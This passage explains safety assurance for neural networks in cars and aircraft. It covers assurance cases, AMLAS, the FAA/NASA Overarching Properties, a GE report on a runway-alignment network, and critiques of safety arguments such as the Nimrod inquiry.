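At a true speed of 20 m/s, the sensor reads between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, so the car displays between 45.01 and 50.01 m. It needs at most 45 m. The proof covers only the function g in this formula, so it remains correct even if worn tyres make the reference fall 8 m short instead of 5. The car may then need 48 m while it displays 45.01 m.

### Assurance cases

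The table lists evidence but does not explain why it is sufficient. An assurance case adds that explanation as an explicit argument, which developers often draw as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They break each claim, called a goal, into smaller goals until evidence directly supports each one. The diagram also records the context and assumptions. For the braking network, the top goal might be "the display never causes an overrun by showing too short a distance". The links in the table would become smaller goals, and the proof would support only one of them.

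AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides argument patterns for machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. A proof belongs in the verification stage. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committees writing the joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 drew on AMLAS. The method also suits carmakers, because ISO 26262 requires a safety case.

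### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering another structure as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. It asks whether the finished product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
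- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the braking network, intent covers the choice of requirement, reference and domain. The proof and the implementation check support correctness. Innocuity concerns behaviour that the specification leaves open. If the specification requires only that the output never be below f, the network could output a runway distance a kilometre longer than necessary without violating it. Developers would have to show that the extra distance is harmless or add an upper limit.

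AMLAS follows the development process. The Overarching Properties instead describe the result, so they fit the FAA's preference for evidence about the finished network, but they leave developers to work out what that evidence should be.

### A runway-alignment network at level A

The most demanding example so far is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report that GE engineers wrote for the FAA in July 2026. It does not represent FAA policy. Paul and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system combines these estimates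 to steer. The hazard assessment classes both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume DAL A.

The example network is small, with four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons before its two outputs. Other researchers had trained it on 179,327 simulated images of one runway, seen from a camera on the right wing and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network's average squared error was four to six times larger at night than in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

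The argument keeps conventional parts of the aircraft under existing standards and applies the Overarching Properties only to the component containing the network. It also requires separate data for development and final qualification, so that neither team can tune its work to the other's data. Images must be prepared the same way in flight as in development, because a property verified on the development images may fail on images prepared differently.

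The example requirements could not serve as the target of a proof. The system "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway, but the requirement sets no limit on the error. A training requirement calls for data that exercise all known variations that could affect the output. An engineer would first need a statement such as "the angle is within 1° for every position in D". Even then, describing all the images that a camera might produce would be difficult.

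Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a network are needed to meet its requirements. Paul and colleagues instead ask developers to list every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and to address each with a requirement on the component or on the systems that use its output. They argue that if the list is complete, no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect. But they acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments, and that their own list is only representative.

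One safeguard requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. It would not trigger if darkness caused all three to make the same error, which is a real possibility if they were trained similarly. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would also travel 60 m before the announcement.

Paul and colleagues present their arguments as a template, without a complete set of evidence, and do not claim to have shown that the system is safe. They also leave open how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in flight.

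### Can an argument persuade without proving?

Paul and colleagues describe an argument as "an attempt to convince others to believe a claim". Critics of assurance cases worry that people arguing that a system is safe may therefore look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was already safe.

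Defenders reply that every approval rests on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. DO-178C rests on the assumption that software is good enough for its level once the developer has met all the objectives, but the standard doesn't explain why. Reviewers can challenge an explicit argument and record their objections in the case itself, as Damour and colleagues did for ACAS Xu.

This reply is persuasive only if independent reviewers look for faults and the claims are specific enough for them to find any. The claim "The output is never below f from 0 to 30 m/s" is specific enough, because a single speed in that range at which the output falls below f would refute it. A claim to meet the GE report's requirement that training data cover "all known" variations is much harder to refute, because omitting a variation that nobody thought of does not violate the requirement.
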